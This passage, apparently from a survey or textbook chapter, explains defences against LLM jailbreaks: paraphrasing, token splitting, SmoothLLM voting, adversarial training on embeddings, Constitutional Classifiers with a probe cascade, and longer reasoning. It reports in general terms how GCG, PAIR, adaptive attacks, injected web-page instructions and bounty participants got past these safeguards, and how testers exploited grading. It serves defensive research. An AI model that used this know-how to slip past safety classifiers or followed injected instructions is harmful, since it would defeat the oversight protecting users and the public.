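Jain and colleagues also tried paraphrasing the prompt with another language model and randomly splitting its tokens into smaller pieces, such as "study" and "ing". Splitting leaves the text the same but changes the tokens the model receives. The table shows how often two open models complied with harmful requests.

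| | Vicuna | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5% | 31% |
| Attack, no defence | 79% | 96% |
| Attack, paraphrased prompt | 5% | 33% |
| Attack, split tokens | 52% | 52% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the attack's effect but left the harmful request in place. A third model, Alpaca, complied with 95% of harmful requests even without an attack, and still complied with 88% after paraphrasing. The defence therefore depends on the model already refusing plainly worded requests. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by 10% to 15%, and Jain and colleagues confirmed that a white-box attacker could get past it.

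Splitting tokens raised Vicuna's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 6% to 11% when there was no attack. Jain and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to refuse such requests only when they were tokenised normally.

Simple filters did better here than on images because text is harder to optimise. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, but has to replace a whole token and test the result. The attack in these experiments used 513,000 model evaluations. Jain and colleagues warned that better search methods could remove the defender's advantage. A year later, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) reported a successful adaptive attack on a perplexity filter in front of a model with strong safety training.

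### SmoothLLM: altered copies and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, noticed that changing a few characters often breaks an attack string. Their defence uses this in four steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and randomly change a share $q$ of the characters in each.
2. Let the model answer every copy.
3. Use a separate judge to mark each answer as harmful or harmless.
4. If more than half are harmful, return one of those. Otherwise return a harmless one.

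A tie counts as harmless, so with two copies the attack has to work on both. Using two copies and replacing 10% of the characters lowered GCG's success rate from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. With more than six copies, the rate fell below 1% on both models.

Robey and colleagues also give a guarantee, which assumes that an attack string fails exactly when at least $k$ of its characters change. In their tests on Llama 2, prompts averaged 168 characters, of which the attack string made up 95. If $k=5$, changing 5% of such a prompt (8 characters) breaks the string in about half of the copies, and a vote over ten copies stops the attack about 62% of the time. Changing 10% (16 characters) breaks the string in 99% of copies, so the vote almost never fails.

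This guarantee is much weaker than the certificate from randomised smoothing, which needs no assumption about how the attacker made the input. SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on how fragile the attack string is, which the defender can't check and the attacker may be able to change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the assumption of fragility by allowing a small share of heavily altered attack prompts to succeed, but the defender still has to estimate that share.

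Robey and colleagues' adaptive attack on SmoothLLM did no better than the ordinary one, but they optimised it against a smooth substitute for the defence. Athalye and colleagues had found that such attacks can be much weaker than those that run the real defence. SmoothLLM helped less against PAIR, an attack that uses ordinary language instead of gibberish, and only halved its success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

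The model has to answer $N$ prompts instead of one, and the altered characters lower its accuracy. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2 fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of characters changed. Robey and colleagues report that a variant avoids this loss without becoming less robust. It answers the original prompt unless every altered copy produced a harmful answer. As described, though, it would also answer the original prompt when the alterations had made an attack fail, so the description may be incomplete. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) instead alters the copies in ways that preserve their meaning.

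### Training on shifted embeddings

Adversarial training needs a new attack for every update, but finding one GCG string can take hours on several GPUs. Jain and colleagues therefore trained a model to refuse harmful prompts written by people. It still complied with 95% of requests under the GCG attack, compared with 96% without this training. This is little evidence about adversarial training itself, because the model never trained on optimised attacks.

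Researchers have since avoided the search for text by altering embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent tokens. In continuous adversarial training, the trainer shifts these numbers with gradient steps to make a harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to refuse anyway. This is the min-max objective from image classification, with embeddings in place of pixels. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) credits a 2024 algorithm called CAT with making such training efficient, and describes a later method, MixAT, that adds some attacks made of real text.

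A shifted embedding usually corresponds to no real word, so it isn't obvious why training on shifted embeddings should protect against real prompts. Fu and Wang (2026) partly explain this in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They prove an upper limit on the error under attack for a simplified, linear model that solves regression problems, and this limit falls as the shifts in training get larger. The proof doesn't cover full-sized language models, though the balance between robustness and usefulness also improved in their experiments on such models.

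Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal activations during training. According to *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), existing versions cover too few kinds of harmful behaviour to protect against the variety of real jailbreaks.

### Classifiers before and after the model

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, puts separate classifiers around its model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons. They argue that a jailbreak that works on only one question is less dangerous, because a non-expert would need reliable answers about many steps.

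The "constitution" is a list of permitted and restricted topics. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals is not. A language model uses the list to write training examples, and other programs translate, reword and disguise them. Two classifiers then learn from these examples:

- The input classifier reads the whole prompt and can block it before the model answers.
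- The output classifier reads the answer as it appears. After every token, it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the service stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They submitted 113 reports, but none described an attack that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. One attack had seemed to succeed, but the researchers traced this to an error in the deployment, not in the classifiers.

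The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a service unusable. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of unfamiliar jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. But it had not gone through the 3,000-hour human test, which covered only the prototype. The later version was also limited to chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list of topics, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

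Rerunning a sample of prompts from the human test showed how much each layer contributed. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and ordinary safety training lowered this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because participants had often changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers.

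### A probe on all traffic, a larger classifier on 5.5%

A classifier can miss a harmful answer if it doesn't also read the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore use an exchange classifier, which reads both. This takes 50% more computation than the two separate classifiers, so they looked for ways to run it less often.

A smaller classifier first reads every exchange and passes about 10% of them to the large one. It can only request this second check, not refuse an exchange, so its false-alarm rate can be high. It uses a third as much compute per exchange as the large classifier, but accounts for about 77% of the two classifiers' total compute because it reads every exchange.

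The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. This takes the numbers that the protected model has already computed while answering, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up. In an example by Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, roughly one twenty-thousandth of what a small language model needs. A prediction then goes as follows:

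1. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes, averaging over recent tokens so that one unusual word does not trigger it.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues.
3. If it passes the threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, the larger classifier reads the exchange.
4. The system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's and refuses if the result is too high.

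Combining the probe's and the classifier's scores worked better than using either alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes. The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Relative compute for the checks | High-risk vulnerabilities | Traffic refused |
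|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the discovery rate for the separate classifiers, 198,000 queries would have revealed about 3.7 vulnerabilities. If discoveries were independent, the chance of finding one or none at that rate would be about 12%. The test involved an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and no attack produced answers to all eight questions with half the detail.

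Cunningham and colleagues contrast the new design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. But in their comparison the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so a large part of the improvement did not come from the new design.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces such cascades to a 2001 method for finding objects in pictures, in which a first step that needed little computation rejected most candidates. Anthropic has also added a check after the answer. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the model assesses each conversation and assigns it a priority for human review. This takes little computation because the model has already processed the text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

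These checks protect only the traffic that passes through them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that for 11 months Anthropic had not switched on its biological-weapons classifiers for contractors.

Adaptive evaluations in 2025 and 2026 found that skilled and persistent attackers could still get past leading safeguards. These evaluations included *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and expert tests of the cascade with two exchange classifiers.

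### Longer reasoning as a defence

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing more steps protects two older OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, against attacks. They gave the models no adversarial training for these tasks and no information about the attacks.

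In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, for example. As the model reasoned for longer, the attack's success rate usually fell towards zero. The same happened in most tests with web pages containing hostile instructions. Some attacks also failed when the model reasoned very little, apparently because it couldn't work out what the attacker wanted.

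Longer reasoning helped much less when the rules left room for interpretation. It can help a model apply a rule, but it can't make up for a developer's failure to make the rule clear. An automated attacker that reworded harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the scoring, because the grader compared each answer with the original harmful request, while the model applied its rules to the reworded one, which might be acceptable.

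Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five levels of reasoning time it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between hardly differed, at 15.6 to 16.8 attempts, and each average came from only 20 successful prompts.

The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on keeping that reasoning private. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning made smaller open models more robust, but made them consistently less robust when attackers could access the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helps most when the model is already fairly robust, for instance after adversarial training. Longer reasoning therefore seems to work better alongside such training than in place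 of it.

### Testing without a perturbation budget

Measuring robust accuracy for images requires a limit on how much the attacker can change them. Jain and colleagues argue that such a limit makes little sense for chatbots, since nobody inspects a prompt for signs of tampering. They propose limiting the attacker's computation instead, measured in model evaluations. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model* proposes a limit on how improbable the text may be. Neither limit suits human testers well, so tests of Anthropic's classifiers measure effort in hours and queries.

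Jain and colleagues also want testers to focus on what they call a grey-box setting, in which attackers lack the parameters of the model and its filters. Anyone who has a model's parameters can remove its refusals by further training, so they don't need a jailbreak. The people who attacked the 2025 prototype knew how the system worked but had no access to its parameters, which put them between the usual black-box and white-box attackers.

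Testers also need a way to decide whether an attack succeeded, because a harmful answer has no label to compare with. For the Constitutional Classifiers, a language model checked each answer against a list of key facts from an unguarded model's answers. The result depends on the pass mark. In the 2025 human test, nine reports answered more than six questions when the pass mark was half the unguarded model's detail, but none answered more than five when it was full detail. Many of the high-scoring answers were long but not very useful, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that participants had mostly exploited the grading. Judges can also make a defence look worse. When SmoothLLM changed too many characters, the model often replied that the question made no sense, and some judges counted this as a successful jailbreak.

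Automated attackers can repeat a test whenever the defence changes, while people are better known for finding unexpected approaches, though that difference may be shrinking. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds at least as many serious jailbreaks as all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers.

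Evaluations of these services measure false refusals instead of clean accuracy. A refusal rate of 0.05% means five refusals in 10,000 queries, though some may be correct. The average also hides differences between kinds of query. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase in false refusals on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and the probe that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.
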